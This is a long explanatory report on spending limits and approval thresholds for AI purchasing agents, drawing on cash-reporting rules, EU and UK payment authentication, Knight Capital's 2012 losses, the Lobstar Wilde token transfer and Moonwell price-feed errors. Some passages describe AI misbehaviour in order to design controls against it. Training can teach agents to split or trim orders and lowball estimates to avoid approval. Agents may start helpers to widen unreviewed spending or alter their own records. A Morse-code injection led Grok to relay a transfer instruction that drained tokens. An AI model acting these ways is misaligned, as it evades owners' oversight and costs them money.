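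An unread report on a cash deposit does less harm than an unread approval request, because the deposit goes through anyway, while an agent's purchase would wait until someone approved it. A company that copied the cash rule by sending every action above an old, low limit to a reviewer would have a large number of requests to review, and each action would be delayed until its review.

The general limit was still $10,000 on August 13, 2026, according to eCFR. In July 2026, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that the Treasury might take steps to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The *STREAMLINE Act*, a Senate bill from the 2025–2026 Congress, would set it at $30,000. But *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a lower limit for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, which must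 report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. A low limit in a few places where the authorities expect more crime is closer to the cost rule than a single national limit, because it accounts for the chance of wrongdoing.

### What could happen with agents

The purchasing studies are about officials, so they provide no direct evidence that AI agents split or trim their purchases. However, the way developers train agents gives a reason to expect it. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

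Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task, minus 0.2 if a person has to approve any step. A single $900 order that needs approval scores 0.8. An attempt that happens to get the same result through smaller orders, none needing approval, scores 1. Over many tasks, training will favour small orders, even if the model doesn't know that a limit exists. Keeping the limit secret wouldn't help much, because the scores would still depend on which orders need approval. A developer can remove this incentive by not deducting points for justified approval requests.

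A company could check its own agents with Carril's method. If orders cluster just below a $500 limit, the cause may only be that shops often charge $499. To find out, the company can raise the limit to $700 for a random half of its agents and see whether their cluster moves. The test needs many orders, and an agent that makes 30 purchases a month would take a long time to make enough for a readable histogram.

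The Czech case also suggests that the software should compare the limit with the price in the seller's binding offer rather than with the agent's estimate. If the agent supplies the estimate, its training can reward low ones just as it rewards small orders.

For splitting, the cash rule is a better model than the purchasing rule. A company that bans splitting "merely" to avoid review would have to establish why an agent placed three orders, and it isn't clear what would prove an agent's purpose. A running total makes that proof unnecessary. It doesn't catch trimming, though, because an agent that buys a $480 laptop when the job needed a $650 one has spent less, and whoever has to use the laptop bears the loss.

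The company also has to decide which orders to add together. Two agents may be buying parts for the same project from different accounts, much as the owner of three businesses in FinCEN's example moved money between companies. If the company kept a separate total for each agent, it would treat their orders as unrelated.

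## Limits on running totals in card payments and stock trading

Since September 2019, European payment rules have used running totals to decide when an online shopper must prove their identity. The rules specify which payments to add together and when the total resets to zero, and a company that sets a running total for its agents must decide both things too. In stock trading, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 through millions of small trades. Nobody enforced the $2 million limit it had set on the account where the unwanted shares piled up.

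### Two ways to count small payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) specifies when payment providers, such as banks and card issuers, must use "strong customer authentication". The payer must supply two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the payer also sees the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code works only for that amount and payee. If a dishonest shop later changes €20 to €200, the code becomes invalid.

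The check takes the payer's time, so the regulation lets providers skip it for some payments. One exemption covers remote payments, such as online purchases, of up to €30 each. The provider may skip the check if at least one of these is also true:

- the payer's previous remote payments since the last check add up to no more than €100;
- the payer has made no more than five such payments since the last check.

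The word "previous" means that the provider leaves the new payment out of the sum. The table shows how each counter, as worded in the regulation, changes over seven purchases.

| Purchase | Price | Total before it | Amount counter | Number before it | Number counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30 | €0 | Skip | 0 | Skip |
| 2 | €25 | €30 | Skip | 1 | Skip |
| 3 | €28 | €55 | Skip | 2 | Skip |
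| 4 | €20 | €83 | Skip | 3 | Skip |
| 5 | €15 | €103 | Check, then reset | 4 | Skip |
| 6 | €10 | €0 | Skip | 5 | Skip |
| 7 | €12 | €10 | Skip | 6 | Check, then reset |

The fourth purchase takes the total past €100 without a check, because only €83 came before it. At most, a payer could spend exactly €100 and then another €30, so the real ceiling is €130. The number counter allows up to €180, or six payments of €30. (Some providers may read the rule as allowing only five.)

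The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Contactless payments at point of sale*, an answer to a bank's question, confirms that a provider may choose either counter and ignore the other. Providers can also choose a counter for each payment, but EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption* then requires them to track both and check the payer as soon as either reaches its limit.

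Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number for a series of €5 purchases. A provider that counts the amount spent interrupts the thief after 21 purchases, worth €105, while one that counts purchases does so after six, worth €30. If each purchase is €30, counting the amount is stricter and interrupts the thief after four. A company that mainly wants to limit its losses should therefore count money, while one that wants to catch a repeated mistake early should also count actions. A company can also count actions that have no price, such as changes to supplier records.

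### A limit that depends on the fraud rate

Another exemption lets a provider skip the check for remote payments of up to €100, €250 or €500 if its fraud rate is no higher than the reference rate for that limit. The reference rate falls as the limit rises. The last column shows each limit multiplied by its reference rate for card payments, which gives the average fraud on a payment of that size.

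| Highest payment without a check | Reference rate, cards | Reference rate, bank transfers | Average fraud on a card payment at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 5 cents |

Suppose a provider handles €10 million of remote card payments in 90 days, of which €4,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.04%, so it may skip checks on payments up to €250. If fraud doubles to €8,000, the rate becomes 0.08%, which qualifies it only for the €100 limit. The provider must tell its regulator about the breach immediately and, if the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, stop using the €250 limit. It can use that limit again once its rate has been at or below the reference rate for one quarter.

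The limit therefore depends on performance, as it should under the cost rule for reviews, where halving the error rate doubles the right limit. The first two card limits fit that rule closely, with an average loss of about 14 cents at each. The €500 limit is much stricter. Its reference rate is 0.01%, whereas a 15-cent loss would correspond to 0.03%.

A provider can exempt a payment only if its fraud rate is low and it has scored the payment for risk and found no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a payee in a high-risk place. The amount is one input among several, so a €40 payment from an infected phone needs a check even if the provider has an excellent record.

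However, the fraud rate covers all the provider's remote payments of the same type, including those it checked, so it can be low even when the rate for unchecked payments is high. Suppose a provider checks €9 million of payments and has €900 of fraud on them, and skips the check on another €1 million and has €4,000 of fraud on those. The combined rate is 0.049%, which qualifies for the €250 limit, although the unchecked payments have a rate of 0.4%. Providers must record the rates separately for regulators, but the combined rate determines the limit. A company that tied an agent's limit to the agent's error rate would do better to calculate that rate from unreviewed actions only.

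The company would also need far more data than one agent produces. An agent that makes 30 purchases a month makes about 90 in a quarter. Even if all 90 were correct, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.13%, the company would need about 2,300 purchases in a row without a mistake. It could combine results from many agents running the same model on the same task, but it would have to start again after switching models.

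Banks also learn about much of their fraud from customers who report payments they didn't make. But when an agent pays 20% too much for printer paper, the error may go unreported. A company that raised the limit whenever nobody reported an error would reward agents whose mistakes are hard to notice.

### Small payments can have more fraud

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found €4.2 billion of payment fraud across the European Economic Area in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. Card fraud made up €1.3 billion of this, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. The rate was 0.091% for remote card payments and 0.007% for those made in person.

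The report also gives fraud rates for card payments that skipped the check. These are the rates for the second half of 2024.

| Exemption | Highest single payment | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in person | €50 | 0.00%, after rounding |
| Low-value, remote | €30 | 0.11% |
| Low-risk, remote | €500 | 0.08% |

The exemption for low-value remote payments had the smallest limit and the highest fraud rate. Contactless payments can be larger but had almost no fraud, probably because a thief needs the card or phone. Payments under the low-risk exemption can be more than 16 times as large as low-value ones, yet less of their value was fraudulent. Providers had screened them for warning signs, which the low-value exemption doesn't require. The comparison doesn't prove that screening caused the difference, since people buy different things for €20 and €400.

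The low-value exemption can still make sense. At a fraud rate of 0.11%, the expected loss on a €30 payment is about 3 cents, and most people would pay more than that to avoid reaching for their phone. A small amount limits how much a thief can take in one payment, but it is a poor guide to how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.

Authentication is also a poor defence when the payer believes the thief. In 2024, criminals manipulated account holders into making 74% of fraudulent bank transfers by value. An account holder who thinks the bank is calling will pass every identity check. A manager reviewing an agent's payment has the same problem if the fake invoice that fooled the agent also looks real to them. In terms of the cost rule, the review then catches almost none of the errors, and sending more payments to the manager won't help.

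The EBA and ECB report that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers. A proposed EU Payment Services Regulation would move some of that cost to the banks. Banks would have 15 business days to refund customers tricked by someone posing as the bank, subject to conditions, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). National governments adopted their position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14.

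### The UK removes its contactless limits

The UK has gone further than the EU in replacing fixed amounts with judgements about performance. Until March 2026, British contactless card payments were limited to £100 each, and the cardholder had to enter a PIN after spending £300 or tapping five times. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, removed the £100 limit and the limits on running totals on March 19, as described in Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. Banks did not rush to change their own limits.

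The FCA's new rules let a provider with strong fraud controls choose its own contactless limit (FCA, *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*). The FCA also encourages providers to let customers set a personal limit or turn contactless payments off. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the FCA would treat a significant rise in fraud as a possible sign that a provider no longer qualifies. This test is more flexible than the EU's table of rates but harder to program, because someone has to decide what counts as significant.

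The UK change covers only contactless payments. For remote payments, the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) has the same structure as the EU exemption, with limits of £25 per payment and £85 or five payments in total.

### How Knight Capital lost its count

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to stock exchanges. To buy 500 shares, for example, it might send five orders for 100 shares each. The router needed a count of the shares it had already bought so that it could stop at 500.

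The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, reconstructs what went wrong. Knight had stopped using Power Peg, a piece of its router's code, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg had included a running count of shares traded. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

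In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the morning of August 1, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which no longer counted filled shares and so kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete.

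From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The faulty code processed 212 parent orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it hadn't meant to buy. It also had about $3.15 billion of short positions in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them later. Getting rid of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

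Knight's average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115. A person examining one of these orders would have seen nothing unusual about its size. Nobody could have examined them all, since Knight was making almost 1,500 trades a second.

### Limits that couldn't stop an order

Knight did limit the price of individual orders, to at most 9.5% above the best offer for a purchase and at least 9.5% below the best bid for a sale. This could catch someone offering $100 for a $10 share, but it didn't limit how many times the router bought the share at $10. The price limit also didn't apply to the 212 parent orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened.

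The unwanted shares went into a holding account called the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unintended positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed that limit almost at once. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so people had to notice a breach and enforce the limit themselves.

Knight's monitoring program, PMON, made the problem hard to notice. It displayed positions after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts, and didn't show the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources.

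The staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers as well. An automatic stop would have given them time to work out the cause before changing anything. Another trading group at Knight already used software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit.

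A firm-wide limit would have needed to be much higher than $2 million, because a broker of Knight's size holds large positions on an ordinary day. Suppose Knight's software had stopped trading automatically once unintended positions reached $500 million. At the average rate of accumulation, that would have taken about three and a half minutes. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $35 million instead of $460 million. By this rough estimate, even a generous limit would have prevented most of the damage if the software had enforced it.

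Other investors also bore some of the harm. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. Knight's $460 million loss doesn't include the harm to other investors, although a faster stop would have reduced both.

### What the market access rule requires

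The SEC had adopted a rule for this kind of danger in November 2010. Its market access rule applies to brokers with direct access to stock exchanges and requires two kinds of financial control:

- **Limits on totals.** The broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed them.
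- **Limits on erroneous orders.** The controls must also be designed to block orders that are too large or badly priced, either one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The rule lets the broker set the amounts but requires the controls to act before an order reaches the market. PMON could only report trades that had already happened. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

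Brokers must also review their controls regularly. Knight had checked that its controls worked as intended, but it hadn't asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A year earlier it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate price quotes. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could send wrong orders for different reasons. A company whose agent overspends could easily make the same mistake, for instance by blocking one shop's website and leaving the agent's total spending unlimited.

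### Ten agents with ten counters

Suppose a company gives each of ten purchasing agents a separate $100 counter. An agent can spend up to $100 without review, after which a person must approve its next purchase. If each agent spends exactly $100, all ten are within their limits, but the company has spent 10 × $100 = $1,000 without any review. If the counters left out the newest payment, as the European amount counter does, each agent could reach $130 and the company's total could be $1,300.

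With one shared counter, the company would review the agents' purchases after they had spent $100 in total. With separate counters, the amount they can spend without review grows with the number of agents. If an agent can start helpers and each helper gets its own $100 limit, 100 helpers can spend another $10,000 without review. The agent can't change its own limit, but it can increase the owner's exposure by starting more helpers.

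The European rules have a version of this problem. EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* concerns family accounts that several people can use. It applies the limits to the account holder, so a relative who is allowed to use the account doesn't get a separate count. However, the provider keeps a separate count for each payment instrument, such as a card. Ten agents sharing one card would therefore share one count, but giving each agent its own card would create ten counts, even if all the money came from the same account.

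If ten agents share a single $100 limit, one busy agent could use it all in the morning and leave the other nine waiting for approval. A company could compromise by following the market access rule, which requires limits for each customer as well as for the firm. For example, it could allow each agent $100 and all ten together $400. No agent could then use more than a quarter of the total, and the company could lose at most $400 before a person reviewed the spending.

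### What to add and when to start again

The software also needs a rule for what to count in the total. If Knight had subtracted its short positions from the shares it owned, its $6.65 billion of unwanted positions would have totaled only $350 million. Similarly, if an agent wrongly pays a supplier $5,000 on the day a customer pays the company $5,000, the bank balance doesn't change, but $5,000 is still at risk. A running total meant to limit mistakes should therefore add up payments without subtracting incoming money. It should also include orders that the agent has placed but not yet paid for, which Knight's position limits left out.

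It is harder to decide whether failed attempts should count. EBA's *Unsuccessful authentications and declined transactions effect on the counters* requires providers to count successful payments and lets them count failed ones too. Leaving out failed payments stops a thief's declined payments from using up the customer's allowance. But an agent whose payments fail 50 times in an hour probably has something wrong with it, even though it has spent nothing. A company could leave failures out of the money total and count them separately.

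The period a limit covers also matters. If a $100 limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 at 11:55 p.m. and another $100 at 12:05 a.m. A rolling total over the past 24 hours prevents this, but it still allows $36,500 a year. The European counters don't reset with time, so someone who makes one €30 purchase a month eventually has to prove their identity. Counters like these can catch a slow loss of money that a daily limit would miss.

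In the European system, the identity check resets the counter. The check shows the payer the amount and payee of the current purchase, but not the earlier purchases that used up the allowance. In the seven-purchase example, approving a €15 purchase clears €103 of earlier payments from the counter. A thief could have made some of them. The payer may find these on a bank statement later, but the provider will already have started a new allowance.

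An agent's owner could make the same mistake by approving a $15 order for printer paper without realising that the approval also lets the agent spend another $100. The approval screen should list every purchase since the last review and reset the counter only if the owner accepts them all. The list takes longer to read than a single purchase, but the owner has to read it only once for every $100 spent.

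## The agent that gave away its whole token holding

A limit on payments works only if the software measures each payment correctly. On February 22, 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens with a quoted value of at least $250,000.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make no mistakes. His own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, mentions no spending limit or approval step.

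### A balance lost in a crash

Soon after the launch, strangers created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and put 5% of the total supply into the agent's wallet. It was a meme coin, a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. When people begged for money online, the agent would often buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR and send them the tokens with a mocking comment.

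Then the agent's session crashed. One of its messages contained a tool name longer than 200 characters, which the model's provider rejected. The message stayed in the conversation history, so every later request failed too. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but this session never reached that step. Pash had to start a new session.

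The agent's files survived, including its notes and a description of its personality. But it had never written down that its wallet held about 52 million tokens, so it started the new session without knowing this. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. In doing so, it relearned the habit of giving tokens away, but it didn't learn how many it held.

A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to Pash, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It saw 52 million tokens, mistook them all for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all. If it had also checked the balance before buying, it could have subtracted that from the new balance to find how many tokens it had bought.

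### What the transfer was worth

| Measure | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Amount the stranger requested | $320 |
| Amount the agent meant to send | $300 |
| Tokens sent, at quoted prices | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| What the recipient got for them | $40,000 |

Sources give different values for the transfer because the price was moving quickly. The agent posted soon afterward that it had given away "a quarter million dollars". The news site ForkLog also reports $250,000, and says the same tokens had risen to $440,000 by the time it published. SolanaFloor gives about $441,000 as the value at the moment of the transfer, and Pash gives $450,000. ForkLog's account seems more likely because it matches the agent's post. If it is right, the higher figures come from a later price.

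The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor. *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) puts the proceeds at $50,000. Either way, the tokens' realisable value, meaning what they would fetch if sold at once, was a small fraction of their face value, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the quoted price.

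### Why the tokens sold for so little

A quoted price comes from recent trades, which may have been small. LOBSTAR traded on an exchange where people buy from and sell to a pool of two assets, here LOBSTAR and SOL. In the usual design, the software sets prices so that the product of the two quantities stays constant, apart from fees.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $10,000, so the quoted price is one cent. If someone sells the pool another 1,000,000 tokens, its token balance doubles, so its dollar balance must halve to keep the product of the two constant. The seller therefore receives $5,000, half of the tokens' $10,000 value at the quoted price.

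| Tokens sold | Face value | Seller receives | Quoted price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $99 | 0.98 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 0.25 cents |
| 4,000,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | 0.04 cents |

In general, if the pool holds D dollars and the tokens have a face value of V, the seller receives

D × V ÷ (D + V).

This is close to V for a small sale but can never exceed D, however many tokens the seller has.

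CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent 'Lobstar' gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that LOBSTAR had only $300,000 of liquidity when the recipient sold. Such figures usually count both sides of the pool, so the pool would have held about $150,000 in SOL. The formula then gives sale proceeds of about $94,000 for tokens with a face value of $250,000, and $112,000 for a face value of $441,000. The reported $40,000 is lower, perhaps because other holders sold first or the pool had shrunk.

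Many meme coins have large holders who would face the same problem. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 meme coins with high returns and found concentrated ownership in 385 of them. In those, the ten largest holders owned 78% of the tokens on average, so they couldn't all sell near the quoted price.

Pash's headline loss of $450,000 overstates the cash he could have raised that afternoon. He might have got more than $40,000 by selling slowly, if new buyers had kept arriving. But the stakes also include losses to other people. The news site HodlFM reports that the market value of all LOBSTAR tokens fell to about $600,000 after the sale, before recovering to more than $8 million. Anyone who sold while the price was falling lost money because of a transfer they had no part in.

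### Memory or a decimal point?

Several press accounts blame a decimal error. Blockchain software stores an amount as a whole number of tiny units, the way a bank might store $3.20 as 320 cents. One LOBSTAR is a million units and one SOL is a billion, so software that confused the two scales would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. On the day of the transfer, an X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but had sent 52.439 million. HodlFM and ForkLog report this as a theory, while Le presents it as the cause.

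Pash's explanation is better supported. The transfer emptied the agent's holding of LOBSTAR, as would happen if the agent mistook its whole balance for its latest purchase. The decimal theory would require the wallet to have held 1,000 times the intended gift by coincidence. Pash could also read the agent's records, whereas Branch posted the decimal theory a day before Pash published his explanation.

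His account doesn't explain why the agent didn't notice that a balance of 52 million tokens was far too high. At that day's prices, $300 bought roughly 50,000 tokens. The agent may not have checked the price. It may also have misread the balance as 52,000, in which case both explanations are partly right.

The agent blamed its own poor arithmetic, according to CryptoRank, but its explanation isn't strong evidence of what went wrong. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents altering their records and concludes that an agent's own account can't settle a claim against it. CryptoRank also raises the possibility that somebody staged the mistake to promote the token, though HodlFM found no public confirmation of this. The publicity did bring in trading fees, and Pash says the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the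 day.

### Four thresholds for one transfer

Whatever the cause, the same transaction reached the blockchain, so we can work out which limits would have stopped it. The table compares it with one of the agent's routine gifts. The last row assumes that the wallet held $50,000 in SOL and $250,000 in LOBSTAR at quoted prices.

| Measure | Example limit | Routine gift | This transfer | Sent to a person? |
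|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the agent believed it was sending | $500 | $300 | $300 | No |
| Number of tokens | 100,000 | About 50,000 | 52 million | Yes |
| Quoted value | $500 | $300 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Share of the wallet's total value | 10% | 0.1% | 83% | Yes |

A limit on the agent's intended amount fails because the agent was wrong about that amount. Lowering the limit to $200 would have held the transfer for review, along with every routine gift. The reviewer would have seen a request for another $300 gift, like the earlier ones, and probably approved it.

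A limit on the number of tokens works even when nobody knows what a token is worth. But somebody has to set it for each kind of token and keep adjusting it as the price changes. At the low point after the recipient's sale, a $300 gift would have required about 500,000 tokens, so the 100,000-token limit would have sent every such gift to review. If the price had instead risen tenfold, the agent could have given away about $5,000 at a time without review.

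The quoted value would have triggered a review under any limit below $250,000. It was several times what the tokens would fetch, but an overestimate makes a review more likely. Even the $40,000 from the actual sale was 80 times a $500 limit. The two valuations would have led to different decisions only if the limit had been between them, such as $100,000.

Overestimates of this kind also cause few needless reviews when the limit is small compared with the pool. By the formula above, somebody selling $500 of LOBSTAR into a pool with $150,000 in SOL would receive about $498. Face value and realisable value differ widely only for large holdings, which are far above a $500 limit anyway. (A price feed that is wrong or manipulated can err in the other direction and let a large transfer through.)

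A limit set as a share of the wallet adjusts to the owner's means, much as the 30% cap in AAMP's buying agent adjusts to the size of a campaign. Applying the limit to each token separately would stop ordinary gifts, because an agent that starts with no LOBSTAR, buys $300 of it and gives it all away sends 100% of its holding every time. Measuring each transfer against the whole wallet avoids this problem but requires a price for everything in it.

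An inflated price can let a transfer avoid review. If the agent sends $20,000 in SOL from a wallet worth $300,000 at quoted prices, the transfer is 6.7% of the total, under the 10% limit. But if the LOBSTAR in the wallet would sell for only $40,000, the wallet is really worth $90,000 and the agent has sent 22% of it. A cautious owner would therefore value tokens leaving the wallet at the quoted price and those that remain at what they would actually sell for.

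Splitting a large transfer into smaller ones can also evade a share limit. An agent that sends 9.9% of its current balance seven times can give away more than half of its original balance without a review, unless the software compares a running total of transfers with the balance at the start of the day.

### Checking the transaction itself

The three limits that would have worked all depend on facts the software can get without asking the agent. Chloe (2026), writing for the crypto news site ChainCatcher, argues that agents need an effective mechanism between the model's reasoning and the wallet that carries out its decisions. For a token transfer, that mechanism could work as follows:

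1. The software takes the transaction that is ready for signing and extracts the recipient, the token and the amount, converting the amount with the token's registered number of decimal places.
2. It looks up the wallet's balance and the token's price itself.
3. It compares the results with the owner's limits and, if the transfer exceeds one, shows them to a person.
4. If the person approves, the wallet signs that exact transaction and no other.

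The third step also makes the review more useful. A reviewer has little reason to object to a "$300 gift to a follower", but would almost certainly stop the transfer if the request read "52.4 million LOBSTAR, about $250,000, the entire holding".

Hua and colleagues apply a similar check after the agent has acted. In their insurance scheme, an agent's provider deposits money and commits to rules that software can test, such as a cap on each payment. If the agent's records show that it broke a rule, the user receives a payout. They discuss the Lobstar transfer as an example and note that checking a cap doesn't require establishing what the agent intended.

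The same check works when someone has deceived the agent. In another case, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and asked the AI model Grok to decode it. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, a program with access to a crypto wallet, which sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

The check depends on having the transaction in a form software can read. Hua and colleagues tested their scheme on three benchmarks, and it detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The figure rose to 79.8% after they changed some of the agents' software to record details such as user permissions as structured data. They also point out that if an agent acts through a general command line, a rule can require approval of the exact command but can't establish what the command did. A wallet owner can avoid that problem by putting the check where the wallet signs transactions,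 since every transfer has to pass through that step.

Pash also initially capped what the agent could lose by putting only $50,000 in the wallet. But anyone can send tokens to a crypto wallet, and strangers had sent enough to raise that limit to several times the original amount. An owner who wants a fixed limit could have incoming tokens moved automatically to a second wallet that the agent can't spend from.

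## Price feeds that were wrong or manipulated

The inflated LOBSTAR price would at least have prompted a review, but a price that is too low can prevent one. On February 15, 2026, the crypto lending platform Moonwell priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, and some of its users lost almost everything they had deposited.

Moonwell is ordinary software rather than an AI agent, but it gets its prices from the same kind of source that a spending limit on a crypto agent would use. That source is a price feed, which crypto developers call an oracle.

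### How lending software uses a price feed

To borrow on such a platform, a user deposits one token as collateral and borrows another. The software doesn't check the user's income, so the collateral is the lenders' main protection. If the software lends up to 75% of the collateral's value, a user who deposits a token priced at $2,200 can borrow up to $1,650.

If the price falls too far, the platform lets anyone repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount (liquidation). For example, a trader might repay $1,000 and receive $1,050 of collateral. Lenders get their money back before the collateral is worth less than the loan. Bots do this automatically, so a wrong price can cause losses before any person sees it (cryptonewz, 2026).

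### Moonwell mistook ether for dollars

The token was cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues to represent ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To find its price in dollars, the software had to multiply that rate by the price of ether, which was about $1,964:

1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200.

Moonwell's report on the incident, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, says that the feed "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate." The feed didn't multiply that rate by the dollar price of ether, so it reported a price of 1.12 ether as $1.12.

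Bots could then repay about $1 of debt and take a whole cbETH. For example, if a user had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,000, a bot could repay $1 of the loan and take the token, worth $2,200. The user would keep the borrowed $1,000 but lose the token, and so be $1,200 worse off. The lenders would still be owed $999, but the debt would have no collateral and the borrower would have no reason to repay it.

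Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, counted 1,096.317 cbETH seized in this way, worth $2.44 million. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the low price. The seizures and these loans left the platform with $1.78 million of bad debt, which nobody is likely to repay. That figure doesn't include the losses of the borrowers whose collateral the bots took.

Moonwell cut its caps on deposits and borrowing within minutes, which stopped people from taking out new loans at the wrong price. But the bots could still liquidate existing ones. Correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and Moonwell could not bypass them.

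The waiting period, which is meant to give users time to notice a harmful change and object, instead kept a harmful price in place. Moonwell could lower its caps quickly but had to wait to repair the feed. A company should check whether its controls on agents have the same gap. Requiring a second person's approval to raise an agent's spending limit makes sense, but any manager should be able to stop the agent at once.

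According to Protos, a Moonwell developer submitted the faulty code with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as co-author. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* recounts that a security auditor at first blamed the model, but later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. He still faulted Moonwell's testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading company Trading Strategy similarly noted that the project had no test of whether a price was sensible.

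Others noticed that the same developer had recorded more than 1,000 code changes in the previous week, or one every ten minutes, day and night. That is too many for anyone to review carefully. A money threshold wouldn't have flagged the dangerous change, because a change to a price calculation has no dollar amount attached.

### What the error does to a $10,000 limit

Suppose a company's agent holds cbETH and needs approval for any transfer above $10,000. The software values each transfer by multiplying the number of tokens by the feed's price, so the agent can send very different quantities without approval at the two prices.

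| Price in the feed | Most whole tokens sent without review | Worth at $2,200 each |
|---|---|---|
| $2,200 | 4 | $8,800 |
| $1.12 | 8,928 | About $19.6 million |

At the feed's wrong price, all the cbETH that bots seized from Moonwell's users would have appeared to be worth only $1,228. A running total in dollars has the same weakness, because it adds up values calculated from the same wrong prices.

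Three months earlier, Moonwell had the opposite error. In November 2025 its feed priced one wrsETH, another token based on ether, at about $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds an attacker began borrowing against the inflated price, which left the platform with $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. At that price, an agent's transfer limit would have been safe but useless, because one dollar's worth of wrsETH would have counted as more than a million dollars. Overvaluing collateral is the dangerous mistake for a lender, while an approval limit on outgoing transfers is unsafe when it undervalues what the agent sends.

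### Mango Markets and a price somebody moved

Prices can also be wrong because someone manipulated them. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto trading and lending platform. He traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's token, MNGO, and then borrowed against contracts whose value rose with it, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. When MNGO's price fell, the collateral no longer covered the loans.

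Manipulation is easiest in thin markets, where a small purchase moves the price a lot. The pool described earlier holds 1,000,000 tokens and $10,000. If somebody spends another $10,000 on its tokens, the pool's dollars double and its tokens halve, so the quoted price rises from one cent to four. A holder of 10 million tokens now appears to have $400,000 of collateral instead of $100,000. The holder could borrow 75% of that from the lending software, or $300,000, which is three times what the holding was worth at the old price.

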